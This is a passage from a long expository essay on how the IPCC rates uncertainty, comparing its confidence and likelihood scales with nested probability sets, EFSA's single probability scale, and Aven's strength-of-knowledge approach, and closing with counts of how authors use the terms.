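- It is extremely unlikely to be below 1 °C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be above 6 °C (medium confidence).

Most readers would conclude that the authors knew more about low and middling values than about very high ones. The trouble starts when a reader does some arithmetic with the first finding:

1. The probability of a value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C is at least 66%.
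2. All other values together therefore have a probability of at most 34%, or 33% with the IPCC's rounded boundaries.
3. Values above 6 °C are among those other values, so their probability is also at most 33%.
4. The IPCC's term for 0 to 33% is "unlikely". The claim follows from the first finding by subtraction alone, so anyone with high confidence in the finding should have high confidence in the claim.

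The reader now has "unlikely above 6 °C (high confidence)", while the IPCC printed "very unlikely above 6 °C (medium confidence)". If the confidence rating applies to the outcome, the same outcome has both high and medium confidence.

The conflict also arises in the other direction. If sensitivity is very unlikely to be above 6 °C, it is very likely to be 6 °C or less, so this claim also has medium confidence. But it covers all the values between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, a range that was given high confidence.

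The IPCC could avoid the conflict by requiring a single confidence level for all statements about one quantity. Authors would then have to give the middle of the range only medium confidence because they were unsure about the tail (the extreme values at one end). The IPCC could instead say that a finding's confidence level doesn't apply to statements that follow from it. Readers then couldn't apply the rating to the result of any calculation, even a subtraction from 100%. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill reject both solutions. They trace the conflict to an ambiguity in the guidance, which asks authors to rate the evidence but doesn't specify exactly which statement it is evidence for.

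### Nested sets of distributions

Their solution uses sets of probability distributions. A distribution assigns a probability to every range of values that a quantity could take. Authors can seldom defend a single distribution for something like climate sensitivity, but they may be able to say which ones are credible. The lowest and highest probabilities that these distributions give an outcome then form its probability range. If C is the set of credible distributions, the range for an outcome x runs

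from the smallest p(x) to the largest p(x), for all distributions p in C.

Each confidence level has its own set of probability distributions, and the set for a higher level contains every distribution in the sets for the lower levels. To claim high confidence, authors have to consider distributions that they could leave out at medium confidence. This usually widens the probability range, so authors gain confidence by giving up precision. Similarly, someone guessing a stranger's age might be fairly sure that he is between 40 and 45, and much surer that he is between 30 and 60.

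*Climate Change Assessments* illustrates this with several curves for climate sensitivity. The table below is a simpler version with invented numbers. Distributions 1 and 2 form the medium-confidence set, and all four form the high-confidence set.

| Distribution | Below 1 °C | 1 to 1.5 °C | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 4.5 to 6 °C | Above 6 °C | Confidence sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 92% | 5% | 0% | Medium, high |
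| 2 | 1% | 5% | 72% | 13% | 9% | Medium, high |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 66% | 12% | 20% | High |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 70% | 10% | 3% | High |

All three findings from 2013 hold in this table. Every distribution in the high-confidence set assigns a probability of at least 66% to values between 1.5 and 4.5 °C and at most 5% to values below 1 °C. Both distributions in the medium-confidence set assign less than 10% to values above 6 °C.

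The claim that the reader derived by subtraction also holds, because all four distributions give a probability of less than 33% to values above 6 °C. "At most 10%, medium confidence" and "at most 33%, high confidence" are therefore compatible. A policymaker can conclude from them that there is good evidence that the chance is below one in ten, and stronger evidence that it is below one in three.

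In the table, the highest probability above 6 °C at high confidence is 20%, the same figure as in *Climate Change Assessments*. Readers could not have worked this out from the published findings, from which they could infer only an upper limit of 33%. The IPCC could have published a tighter limit if it had assessed the tail at high confidence. Readers can infer even less about the range at very high confidence, because the IPCC claimed nothing at that level. That range might be slightly wider, or too wide to be useful.

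### The consistency test

The nested sets also show whether several findings about one quantity are consistent. The findings are consistent if there are nested sets of distributions, one for each confidence level and each containing at least one distribution, such that every finding holds for all the distributions in the set for its confidence level. The 2013 findings are consistent because the table gives such sets.

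A medium-confidence finding can be more precise than a high-confidence one, but it can't contradict the high-confidence finding. Suppose the IPCC had kept its high-confidence finding that climate sensitivity is "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and had added with medium confidence that it is "more likely than not" above 4.5 °C. Every distribution in the medium-confidence set also belongs to the high-confidence set, so it must give at least 66% probability to the "likely" range. That leaves at most 34% for values above 4.5 °C, but "more likely than not" requires more than 50%, so no distribution can satisfy both findings.

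Checking a group of findings usually takes no more than two sets of possibilities, and the quantity doesn't need a smooth probability curve. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill apply the test to a 2013 finding that monsoon onset dates are likely to be early or not to change much. They divide the possibilities into "early or little change", with a probability of at least 66%, and "substantial delay", with a probability of at most 33%.

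*Climate Change Assessments* acknowledges that the sets have a consequence for combined findings that some people may find implausible. Suppose one team has high confidence that low rainfall is likely, and another has high confidence that low temperatures are likely. Under the model, they must also have high confidence that both statements are correct. Yet if each team has some chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is normally greater than the chance for either team alone. The model does prevent the cruder mistake of concluding that a season with both low rainfall and low temperatures is likely, because two probabilities of 66% guarantee only that the combination has a probability of at least 32%.

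### The Sixth Assessment's ranges

The 2021 findings on climate sensitivity are a harder case, because a single range has different confidence terms at its two ends. The IPCC gave a very likely range of 2 °C (high confidence) to 5 °C (medium confidence), a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C (high confidence) and a best estimate of 3 °C. According to the IPCC's *Figure 7.18*, a very likely range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so at most 5% of the probability lies beyond each end. The findings then amount to three probability statements:

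- The probability of a value below 2 °C is at most 5% (high confidence).
- The probability of a value between 2.5 and 4 °C is at least 66% (high confidence).
- The probability of a value above 5 °C is at most 5% (medium confidence).

The likely range leaves a probability of at most about 33% for values outside it, so the probability of a value above 5 °C is also at most about 33%, with high confidence. If the probability outside the range is split equally between the two sides, this limit falls to about 17%. As in 2013, the upper tail has a strict limit with medium confidence and a looser one with high confidence.

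The findings pass the test. A distribution could give 3% to values below 2 °C, 10% to 2–2.5 °C, 70% to 2.5–4 °C, 13% to 4–5 °C and 4% to values above 5 °C. It meets all three conditions, so it can form the medium-confidence set by itself. Moving 6 percentage points from the 4–5 °C band to values above 5 °C gives a second distribution, with 10% in the upper tail. This one meets only the two high-confidence conditions, so it belongs only to the high-confidence set.

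The model also gives the IPCC's confidence in the 2 to 5 °C range as a whole, which the published sentence doesn't state. At medium confidence both limits hold, so the range has a probability of at least 90% and is "very likely". At high confidence only the lower limit holds, but the range contains the narrower likely range, so its probability is still at least 66% and readers can call it "likely (high confidence)".

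A list of changes to the first chapter of the 2021 IPCC report shows that the chapter originally gave the very likely range of 2 to 5 °C without a confidence term. Under the rule on omitted terms, this would have signalled high or very high confidence in both ends of the range and hidden the difference between them. The IPCC replaced the sentence with the version that has split ratings, so readers learned that it had weaker support for the upper limit, which is the important one for anyone planning for severe warming.

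The split ratings fit the proposal, but they don't show that the IPCC had adopted it. The published ranges include one explicit statement about the upper tail, but readers still have to derive the looser statement themselves.

### How confidence could affect a decision

The IPCC's guidance recommends no particular way for policymakers to respond to a confidence rating. *Climate Change Assessments* suggests a decision model from Hill's *Confidence and decision* (2013). Under this model, the more important a decision is, the more confidence people should have in a probability before they rely on it.

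Hill describes a regional governor deciding whether to permit a factory. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the probability of harmful fumes reaching nearby maize fields is at most 1 in 100,000, and grants permission. The factory project collapses, and a company then asks to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability of pollen reaching the neighbouring crops is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. A standard expected-value calculation gives the same answer for both decisions, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand doesn't change which option is better. The governor still hesitates to rely on the experts' figure. Hill considers this reasonable, because the governor may trust the figure enough for the smaller decision but not for the larger one.

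The following example is invented, but its reasoning follows Hill's model. A flood barrier costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 100 if a flood came. An assessment puts the probability of a flood at no more than 10% with medium confidence, and no more than 33% with high confidence. The town council uses a cautious rule called maximin expected utility. It calculates each option's expected result under every probability distribution in the relevant set, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

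| Confidence the council requires | Highest probability of a flood | Worst expected loss without the barrier | Cost of the barrier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10% | 10 | 20 | Don't build |
| High | 33% | 33 | 20 | Build |

Suppose the cost and the loss are in thousands of dollars and the barrier would protect a storage shed. The council may accept medium confidence and therefore leave the shed unprotected. If the amounts are in millions and the barrier would protect a hospital, the council may require high confidence and therefore build. The ratio of cost to loss is the same in both cases, so a council that always used the same probabilities would have to treat the shed and the hospital alike.

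In the version that Hill analyses in detail, the stakes of an option are the worst consequence it could have. The decision maker also needs a rule, which Hill calls a "cautiousness coefficient", that assigns a confidence level to each level of stakes. A more cautious council would require high confidence even for the shed.

The council's decision changes at a flood probability of 20%. If the 33% came only from subtraction, a direct assessment at high confidence might have produced a limit of 15%, and the council would not have built the barrier for the hospital either. Leaving readers to derive the second limit can therefore lead them to spend money unnecessarily.

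Hill's model suits the IPCC's scale because it needs only the order of the confidence levels. Several other models give each distribution a numerical weight and use the weights to combine the expected results. With the terms "medium" and "high", IPCC authors can tell a council that they have more confidence in one statement than in another, but not how much more.

The model also separates the roles of scientists and governments. Scientists judge which distributions belong in each set, and governments decide what is at stake and how cautious to be. According to *Climate Change Assessments*, the IPCC's current practice mixes these roles. A team may be able to write either "likely (medium confidence)" or "more likely than not (high confidence)" about the same outcome. If it prints only one, it has in effect chosen a level of caution for its readers, and the guidance doesn't cover how to choose.

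*Climate Change Assessments* found no case in which the IPCC gave probabilities for the same range of values at two confidence levels. It recommends that authors give both where the evidence allows and the result would be informative. It also suggests that policymakers say at the start of an assessment which confidence levels they need.

By contrast, the philosopher John Broome argues that people who lack firm probabilities should still use expected value, with the best probabilities they can find. If the council's best estimate of the flood probability were 5%, its expected loss without a barrier would be 5, and it would build neither barrier. On this view, Hill's cautious council pays 20 to protect the hospital because of a probability distribution that its experts may find barely credible.

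Hill's general approach doesn't require the maximin rule, and a less extreme rule can reverse the decision. If the flood probability lies between 0 and 33% and the council weights the best and worst expected results equally, it calculates a loss of 16.5 without a barrier and doesn't build. The council therefore can't decide what to do from the confidence rating alone. Dethier's warning about using IPCC probabilities to calculate expected costs applies to every version of this calculation.

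### What authors would have to change

The proposal would change the order in which authors work. The current guidance puts confidence before probability, so authors give an outcome such as "above 6 °C" a confidence level before they state its probability. Under the proposal, they would need a candidate statement, such as "at most 10%", before they could rate their confidence in it. They would need a separate rating for any looser limit they also wanted to report.

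This would mean more work, and Helgeson, Bradley and Hill concede that stricter procedures could take time away from reading the literature. *Climate Change Assessments* also calls it impractical to report every probability at every confidence level. The consistency check would take much less work, since authors could apply it to a few important findings after drafting them.

Readers would sometimes find two statements about the same outcome where they expect one, such as "very unlikely (medium confidence)" and "unlikely (high confidence)". These look contradictory to anyone who doesn't know that the first range lies inside the second, and even a single wide range is hard to interpret. Authors could put the second statement in the traceable account, but fewer policymakers would then see it.

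Different teams would also have to mean the same thing by "high confidence". Confidence has no common scale comparable to the 0 to 1 scale for probability, and *Climate Change Assessments* calls developing one a major challenge. Without such a scale, a council that requires high confidence may hold one chapter to a stricter standard than another.

### The dispute over where the distributions come from

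*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the proposal is unworkable because IPCC authors have no suitable distributions to sort into sets. They could take distributions from published studies, but each of these typically draws on only part of the evidence, such as past climates or recent warming. Nobody who knew all the evidence would accept one of them as an overall view of climate sensitivity. The highest and lowest probabilities from a collection of them would therefore be arbitrary.

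Authors could instead start from distributions that each use all the evidence but make different assumptions, such as different priors. Few such distributions exist. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* cites 2020 work on climate sensitivity by Sherwood and colleagues as one of the first attempts at one, even though researchers have studied sensitivity far longer than most climate variables. The distributions would also all rest on the same evidence, so the weight of evidence could not be a reason to rank one above another. The critique finds no principled way in the literature to rank them.

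It also objects that Hill's theory lets people trade precision for confidence. They can become more confident just by making a vaguer claim, with no change in their evidence, so it is hard to see how confidence could measure the evidence.

In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that the critique rests on two misunderstandings. They defend the trade-off and say that opposition to it comes from an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC. They also deny that their proposal commits authors to any particular procedure for producing confidence ratings. They add that, contrary to the critique, the IPCC used a version of the disputed procedure in the Sixth Assessment Report.

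The trade-off is easier to defend if confidence measures the support for a particular statement. Suppose that past climates, recent warming and climate models all support a limit of 33% for the upper tail, but only the models support a limit of 10%. The looser limit then has more evidence and more agreement behind it, although the total evidence is the same. This is close to the explanation that Helgeson, Bradley and Hill gave in 2018, and it doesn't require ranking priors.

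The objection about sources is strong against a team that tries to list and sort distributions one by one. It matters little for the consistency test, which requires only that suitable sets could exist. Hill's model doesn't need a full list in simple cases either, since the town council used only two upper limits. But the authors would still have to justify each limit, and the proposal includes no method for deciding how much support a limit needs to merit high confidence.

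Hill (2022) later extended the theory of nested sets to cover how people should revise their beliefs when they meet contrary evidence. IPCC authors face this problem in every new assessment, when they have to decide whether a limit that once had only medium confidence now deserves more.

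## The case for using one scale

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill would keep both scales and relate them more carefully. Other researchers want authors to state a probability wherever they can and to do without a separate confidence rating. They rely on three arguments that often appear together, although a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others:

- Confidence in a finding is a degree of belief, and a degree of belief is a probability.
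- Two scales are too complicated to apply consistently, so authors should use one wherever one is enough.
- Authors can allow for doubts about a model by widening a probability range, so they don't need a second term for those doubts.

### Confidence as a degree of belief

Choices between bets can reveal the degree of belief that a Bayesian calls a probability. Suppose an IPCC author can choose between two bets for the same prize. She wins the first if climate sensitivity turns out to be below 6 °C, and the second if she draws a red ball from an urn. She prefers the bet on sensitivity when 80 of the urn's 100 balls are red, and she prefers the urn when 95 are red. Her probability that sensitivity is below 6 °C is therefore between 80 and 95%. That probability already takes account of thin evidence and of models that may share a flaw, because both affect how likely she thinks she is to win,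 so there is no further doubt for a separate confidence term to express.

On this view, the IPCC was wrong to tell readers not to interpret confidence as a probability, because "medium confidence" is a probability that the authors haven't stated. In *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties*, the risk researchers Aven and Renn (2015) criticised the 2010 guidance's treatment of probability as unclear. They saw no good reason why IPCC authors could not put a number on their confidence if probability means degree of belief.

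*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which deals with expert judgements of sea level rise, argues that no "right" probability distribution exists for something like the collapse of an ice sheet: "there is only the quantification of subjective uncertainty". It therefore rejects the common objection that nobody knows the right probabilities. Risk analysts have worked with poor data and unvalidated models for over 50 years, on subjects such as nuclear safety and earthquakes. They also test experts' probabilities against known outcomes and give more weight to the experts who do well. Nobody can test "medium confidence" in this way, because it doesn't imply how often such findings should turn out to be true.

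Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that analysts often feed a report's findings into further models, such as a calculation of flood damage, and can't use a qualitative rating in them. He favours expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for their judgements. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he writes that the answers are often subjective probability distributions. He doesn't recommend elicitation for every question, because it requires experts whose knowledge can support a prediction, and he warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for research.

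Opponents of the Bayesian view worry about false precision. A team that has read six conflicting studies and writes "72%" appears to know far more than it does. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, met this objection when it prepared its rules on uncertainty. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) reply in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* that experts who find a probability too precise should adjust it. They can, for example, give a range of 66 to 90%, which means that their exact probability would fall within it if they took more time.

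This deals with precision but not the weight of evidence, because the gambler would still give both of Keynes's coins a 50% chance of heads. A Bayesian can show the difference by also assigning probabilities to each coin's possible long-run rates of heads. For the tested coin, which landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, the rate has about a 94% chance of lying between 47% and 53%. For the untested coin, the chance is only 6% if every rate is equally probable at the start.

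A probability scale can show the weight of evidence if the finding depends on an underlying quantity, such as a coin's bias, but many findings don't. For example, a team may give a 50% chance that a particular tax reduced emissions in a particular country, and readers will see the same 50% whether the team found two studies or two hundred.

### Likelihood alone where authors can give it

A 2017 proposal depends much less on the meaning of probability. In *Unleashing expert judgment in assessment*, Katharine Mach and colleagues, some of whom had helped write the 2010 guidance note, examined how IPCC teams had used the framework in the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. They counted terms, and also concluded that teams had handled the relationship between confidence and likelihood in different ways without making their choices transparent.

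They would drop the confidence scale. Authors would still evaluate evidence and agreement, but would summarise them as one of five levels of scientific understanding. Where authors could also give a likelihood, they would preferably print it alone. Most readers would see only one uncertainty term per finding, although the IPCC would still have two scales.

Readers are less likely to mistake the new name, "understanding", for a probability. "High confidence" sounds like a statement of how sure the authors are that something is true, whereas "understanding" refers to the state of the research. Physicists understand a coin toss well and still give heads a 50% chance, and readers are unlikely to find that contradictory.

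Printing only the likelihood loses information. In 2013, the IPCC found with medium confidence that climate sensitivity is "very unlikely" to be above 6 °C, which means a probability of at most 10%. Under the proposal, authors could print this finding without its confidence rating, but readers would assume that the 10% limit was as well supported as the findings about lower values. Authors could instead weaken the term to "unlikely", but this would raise the limit to 33%, and readers would lose the stricter estimate.

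Authors also need a finding to which they can assign an informative probability. In 2014, for example, Working Group II wrote with high confidence that complementary actions by individuals, communities and governments can enhance adaptation planning. Because of the word "can", a single success would make this true, so its probability is close to 100% and not useful. To give an informative probability, the group would have to rewrite the finding, perhaps as a claim that cities with national funding complete more of their planned flood defences within five years than cities without it. A study could settle that claim, but the literature may contain little about it.

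EFSA says assessors should reword vague questions and conclusions so that they are well defined. Benford and colleagues call a question well defined if assessors could, at least in principle, settle it in a way they would all accept. They suggest describing a study that would settle it, even an impossible one such as weighing everyone in the EU at the same moment. Assessors then replace ambiguous terms such as "high", and terms such as "safe" that imply a decision about acceptable risk. Any conclusion that can be reworded this way answers a yes/no question, so assessors can give it a probability even if the evidence consists entirely of narrative reviews.

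The companion document, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, goes further and doubts that scientists should assess a question at all if they can't define it well. That doubt is reasonable for a claim that climate change will "seriously" affect a region, which the InterAcademy Council objected to in 2010. It is too strict for a general pattern that researchers have noticed across many dissimilar case studies. EFSA mostly answers specific questions from officials who must make a decision, whereas IPCC authors also have to report what a whole literature contains. Mach and colleagues' approach avoids this problem because authors could describe the understanding behind such a finding without giving it a probability.

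The IPCC didn't use the scale proposed in the 2017 article in its Sixth Assessment, although its figure of the existing framework reproduces a diagram from that article.

### Widening a range to allow for doubts about models

The IPCC has often used a single likelihood term to cover both the results of models and its doubts about them. In 2013 it had projections from CMIP5, a large international set of climate models. For the path with the highest emissions, these models projected an average warming of 3.7 °C by 2081–2100, compared with 1986–2005, with a range of 2.6 to 4.8 °C from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

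The IPCC assigned only "likely" to a range of projected warming that contains 90% of the model results. If the models were a fair sample of what could happen, warming would have a 90% probability of falling within that range, and the IPCC could have called it "very likely". But climate models are not independent samples of all possible climates, because research groups share code and simplify some of the same processes. Warming could therefore be more likely to fall outside the range than the spread of the models suggests.

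Using a lower likelihood term for the same range has the same effect as keeping the term and widening the range. The table below shows how large the change could be if the probabilities follow a bell curve centered on 3.7 °C and "likely" here means exactly 66%, the lowest probability the term allows.

| | Models at face value | After the change to "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of warming between 2.6 and 4.8 °C | 90% | 66% |
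| Chance of warming above 4.8 °C | 5% | 17% |
| Range with a 90% chance of containing the warming | 2.6 to 4.8 °C | 1.8 to 5.6 °C |

With a single scale, someone planning a sea wall gets one statement that already allows for doubts about the models. Otherwise, the planner would get a 90% range from the models and a separate warning not to trust them completely, and would have to guess how much difference the warning should make. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* argues for numbers more generally, on the grounds that anyone who acts on an estimate has to judge, at least implicitly, how wrong it might be, and assessors can judge this better than the people they advise.

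Planners who skip the assessment and use model output directly don't get this allowance. In *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016) use the IPCC's treatment of the CMIP5 results to argue that relying directly on model output is unwarranted for local projections too, and that subjective expert judgement should have a central role in producing them. Their argument supports the widening, but it also shows that no formula determines its size. Readers can't tell from "likely" whether the IPCC lowered the probability from 90% to 85% or to 66%, or whether the additional probability lies above 4.8 °C or below 2.6 °C, which matters a great deal for a sea wall.

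Widening also hides the reason for it, as weakening "very likely" would have done for Arctic sea ice. The IPCC would also have written "likely" if it had trusted the models completely but only 66% of the results lay between 2.6 and 4.8 °C. In that case, better observations, for example of clouds, might reduce the disagreement between the models. In reality, the models may share a flaw, and researchers would need independent evidence, such as records of past climates. A research funder who reads only "likely" can't tell which project to support.

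*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* calls the uncertainty expressed by the IPCC's likelihood terms "direct" and the uncertainty expressed by its confidence terms "indirect". A widened range combines the two. In a note to its 2013 projections, the IPCC said it had allowed for additional uncertainties and for different levels of confidence in the models, but it didn't identify those uncertainties or say how large the allowance was.

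Supporters of a single scale can reply that the funder wouldn't have learned much from a confidence term either, because "medium confidence" could reflect too few studies, poor data or a shared flaw in the models. Readers need a written explanation to know which, and authors can attach one to a probability just as well, as EFSA requires.

### How the European Food Safety Authority uses a single scale

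EFSA applies its rules to all its scientific assessments. Assessors list the sources of uncertainty in both their evidence and their methods, and work out which ones affect the conclusion most. They then give a probability that reflects the combined effect of as many of these sources as possible. When the evidence is statistical, they still have to allow for doubts about the choice of data and model, which the statistics don't cover.

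Assessors may first rate individual sources of uncertainty in words, such as the reliability or consistency of the studies. Benford and colleagues tell them to use these ratings to inform a probability judgement, and not to combine the ratings with a matrix or fixed rule unless they can justify that particular rule. IPCC authors, by contrast, may give a confidence level without a probability.

For approximate judgements, EFSA recommends a scale that it adapted from the IPCC's. The upper halves of the two scales look like this:

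| EFSA term | EFSA range | Nearest IPCC term | IPCC range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |

EFSA's ranges don't overlap, so an assessor who writes "likely" also claims that the probability is no higher than 90%. On this scale, calling the IPCC's warming range "likely" would have meant that there was at least a 10% chance of warming outside it. Assessors must print the numbers next to the term, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)". They may combine neighbouring ranges or choose their own. If they can't exclude any part of the scale from 0 to 100%, they must report the question as inconclusive.

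Probabilities also allow the kind of further calculation that Morgan wants. In an example from Benford and colleagues, people's intake of a substance depends on its concentration in a food and on how much of the food they eat. Assessors judge that

- the probability that the concentration exceeds 10 mg/kg is less than 10%;
- the probability that consumption exceeds 0.2 kg a day is less than 5%.

Intake can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day only if at least one of these limits is exceeded, and the probability of that is less than 10% + 5% = 15%. This holds even if the two quantities are related, for example because people eat more of the most contaminated product. Two findings with "medium confidence" and "high confidence" would not allow any such calculation.

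The method is in regular use. *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, an EFSA assessment of "mad cow disease", used a probabilistic model of the infectivity in gelatine made from the bones of one infected animal. EFSA's experts listed the uncertainties outside the model and accounted for them by consensus when judging the overall answer. The IPCC did much the same with its warming projections, but EFSA's experts also recorded the expected effect of each source of uncertainty.

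In *Microbiological safety of aged meat*, five experts individually judged how certain they were that each of five statements was correct, then agreed on a probability for each. A separate table explains their reasons, listing the source of each uncertainty, its cause and its effect on the conclusions. Such a table answers much of the objection that a single scale loses information, since a funder can use it to see what further research might change. But the table is in an appendix, so anyone who reads only the conclusions will miss it.

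EFSA's experts don't always follow the standard scale. In *Welfare of broilers on farm*, which covers chickens raised for meat, they rated their conclusions with three ranges: more than 50%, 66 to 100% and 90 to 100%. These ranges overlap, as the IPCC's do. The experts apparently thought it was enough to decide how strong a claim they could defend, without setting an upper limit on its probability.

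The probability does not cover every uncertainty. Benford and colleagues require assessors to describe the uncertainties left out and state their assumptions about them, so the published probability is conditional on those assumptions. Assessors may not call an unquantified uncertainty "minor" or "large", because if they know enough to judge its size, they can include it, at least roughly, in the probability. The rule is consistent, but it can leave readers with a probability of 95% and a list of gaps that might undermine it.

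EFSA is also stricter than the IPCC about ranges. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* discourages giving a range without a probability, because such a range has no defined meaning. The IPCC allows these ranges under criterion D of its guidance, and in 2013 it gave one, with "low confidence", for carbon from thawing permafrost. Under EFSA's rules, the IPCC would have had to give that range a probability, however approximate, or report that it could not reach a conclusion.

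The method would be harder to apply to an IPCC report than to gelatine or aged meat. Each report contains thousands of findings from a very uneven literature, and the IPCC can't hold a formal elicitation for each one. EFSA allows a quick option for urgent work, in which assessors judge all the uncertainties together in one step. But this option relies most heavily on unaided judgement, and Benford and colleagues consider it less reliable than calculating with separate probabilities for the largest uncertainties.

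### Aven's judgement of the strength of knowledge

Terje Aven shares the Bayesian view that an assessor's probability is a degree of belief, but he doesn't think the probability is enough on its own. In his approach, assessors give a probability, either exact or as a range, and also judge the strength of the knowledge behind it.

Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable, relevant data, experts broadly agree, and researchers understand the process well enough for their models to predict it. It is weak if at least one of these conditions is far from met, for example because there is hardly any data or experts strongly disagree. Cases in between count as medium. A finding about climate sensitivity might read "at most a 10% chance of more than 6 °C, based on knowledge of medium strength".

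Aven's approach therefore keeps a second layer. His conditions concern much the same things as the IPCC's evidence and agreement, and his version of the finding looks very similar to "very unlikely (medium confidence)". Anyone who cites his criticism of the IPCC to support a single scale is leaving out this second layer.

His approach still differs from the IPCC's in two ways. The probability always represents the assessors' own belief after considering everything they know, so readers don't have to wonder whether "very likely" is just a model's output. Assessors can also give a probability when their knowledge is weak, which the IPCC's high-confidence rule doesn't allow. They would give both coins a 50% chance of heads and rate their knowledge as strong for one and weak for the other.

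This makes the second layer more useful than it is under the IPCC's rules, because it can distinguish between equal probabilities backed by different levels of knowledge. But it also means publishing poorly supported numbers, and someone who copies one into a spreadsheet can easily leave out the words "weak knowledge".

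## Do IPCC authors apply the scales consistently?

IPCC authors have to use the terms as the guidance defines them, whether the IPCC separates the two scales, links them or prints only one. Researchers have tested whether they do mainly by counting the terms in published reports. Counts show which scale authors prefer and where they use it, but not whether two teams with the same evidence would choose the same term, so researchers have also interviewed and surveyed authors.

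### Counts for the Fourth and Fifth Assessments

Mach and colleagues counted the terms for likelihood, confidence, and evidence and agreement in the Summaries for Policymakers and the chapter executive summaries. They compared the Fourth Assessment with the Fifth, which was the first written under the 2010 guidance.

Working Group I used likelihood terms more than the other two groups in both assessments. Between the two assessments, confidence terms became more common in all three groups, the total number of uncertainty terms rose, and low-certainty findings became rarer in the Summaries for Policymakers.

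None of this shows that authors broke the rules. Working Group I assesses more model results, which can yield probabilities. Working Group III had used neither likelihood nor confidence in 2007, so any use of the confidence scale in its next report counted as an increase.

Chapters also often contain the phrase "robust evidence, high agreement", which is harder to defend because the 2010 guidance tells authors to give a confidence level or a probability in exactly that case. Mach and colleagues attribute such choices to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences". They were judging a process they had helped to run. Mach worked on the Fifth Assessment with Chris Field, a co-chair of Working Group II, as Stanford News' *Stanford researcher examines unsung hero of science* recounts.

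In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) counted the calibrated terms, which the IPCC prints in italics, in all of Working Group I's 2013 report except the introductory chapter. They found 3,191, of which 1,979 (about 62%) were confidence terms and 1,212 were likelihood terms, even though Working Group I relied on likelihood more than the other working groups did. The report's Summary for Policymakers was more evenly split, with 136 confidence terms and 120 likelihood terms.

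Most of the ratings were moderate. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that humans are changing the climate.

The ratings alone don't support that conclusion. Authors can get a higher rating by making a weaker claim, so a report with mostly precise, ambitious findings would have a lower average rating than one with mostly safe, general findings. The count also leaves out findings that the IPCC considers established enough to state as fact, without a confidence or likelihood term.

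The count is more useful for comparing parts of the report. The chapters, executive summaries, technical summary and Summary for Policymakers each had an average confidence rating between 3.1 and 3.5 on the five-step scale. In 2013, Working Group I apparently did not reserve the Summary for Policymakers for its most certain findings.

### Counts for the special reports

Janzwood extended Mach and colleagues' analysis to the special reports on 1.5 °C of warming (2018), on land (2019) and on the ocean and cryosphere (2019). He also counted the terms in the main text of the chapters, which Mach and colleagues had left out.

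The Summaries for Policymakers had become much denser. In the Fourth Assessment they averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms per page, while the land and ocean summaries had 11.0 and 10.8. Most of the terms now came from the confidence scale:

| Summary for Policymakers | Confidence terms | Evidence and agreement terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C of warming | 79.4% | 0% |
| Land | 93.6% | 1.5% |
| Ocean and cryosphere | 98.5% | 0.5% |

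Likelihood terms should make up about 5% of the total in the land report and 1% in the ocean report, once the share of confidence terms is subtracted. The same subtraction gives 20.6% for the 1.5 °C report, but Janzwood gives 6.4%. Confidence terms are far more common than likelihood terms under either figure.

The authors' backgrounds probably explain part of this. In all three special reports, more of the authors who had worked on the main assessment reports came from Working Group II than from any other group. In the 1.5 °C report, one chapter had 42% of the authors from Working Group I and 71% of the likelihood terms. These authors may have kept their habits from Working Group I, or their chapter may have had more model results to assess.

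Low-certainty statements were fairly common in the chapters but nearly absent from the Summaries for Policymakers. Terms for evidence and agreement followed the same pattern. The authors Janzwood interviewed said that summaries have little space and that governments want to hear what scientists know. One imagined delegates responding to a list of low-confidence findings by asking, "why are you telling us about it?"

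This selection is consistent with the guidance, under which authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern. But as a result, readers can learn little about the state of the research from the mix of ratings in a Summary for Policymakers. The selection also differs from what Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found in the 2013 report, so the working groups may differ in how they choose findings as well as in how they label them.

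Authors also merge findings when they write summaries. Suppose a chapter concludes that drought will reduce harvests in a region (high confidence) and that food prices there will rise (medium confidence). In the executive summary, the authors might write that drought will reduce harvests and raise prices (medium confidence). Readers can no longer tell that the evidence on harvests was better. Interviewees called such merging common practice, and one said their team took care to keep the link to the underlying evidence visible. The guidance asks authors to rate findings separately when one depends on another, as prices depend on harvests here.

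The number of terms counted also depends on page layout. Two chapters in the special reports had about twice as many terms per page as any other chapter in the same report, because their authors put many ratings into tables and figures as colours and symbols. One author described the chapter teams as mostly "winging it" with such graphics. In the 2013 report, the boxes, figures and tables of a single chapter on regional climate contained 28% of all the terms in the report's chapters.

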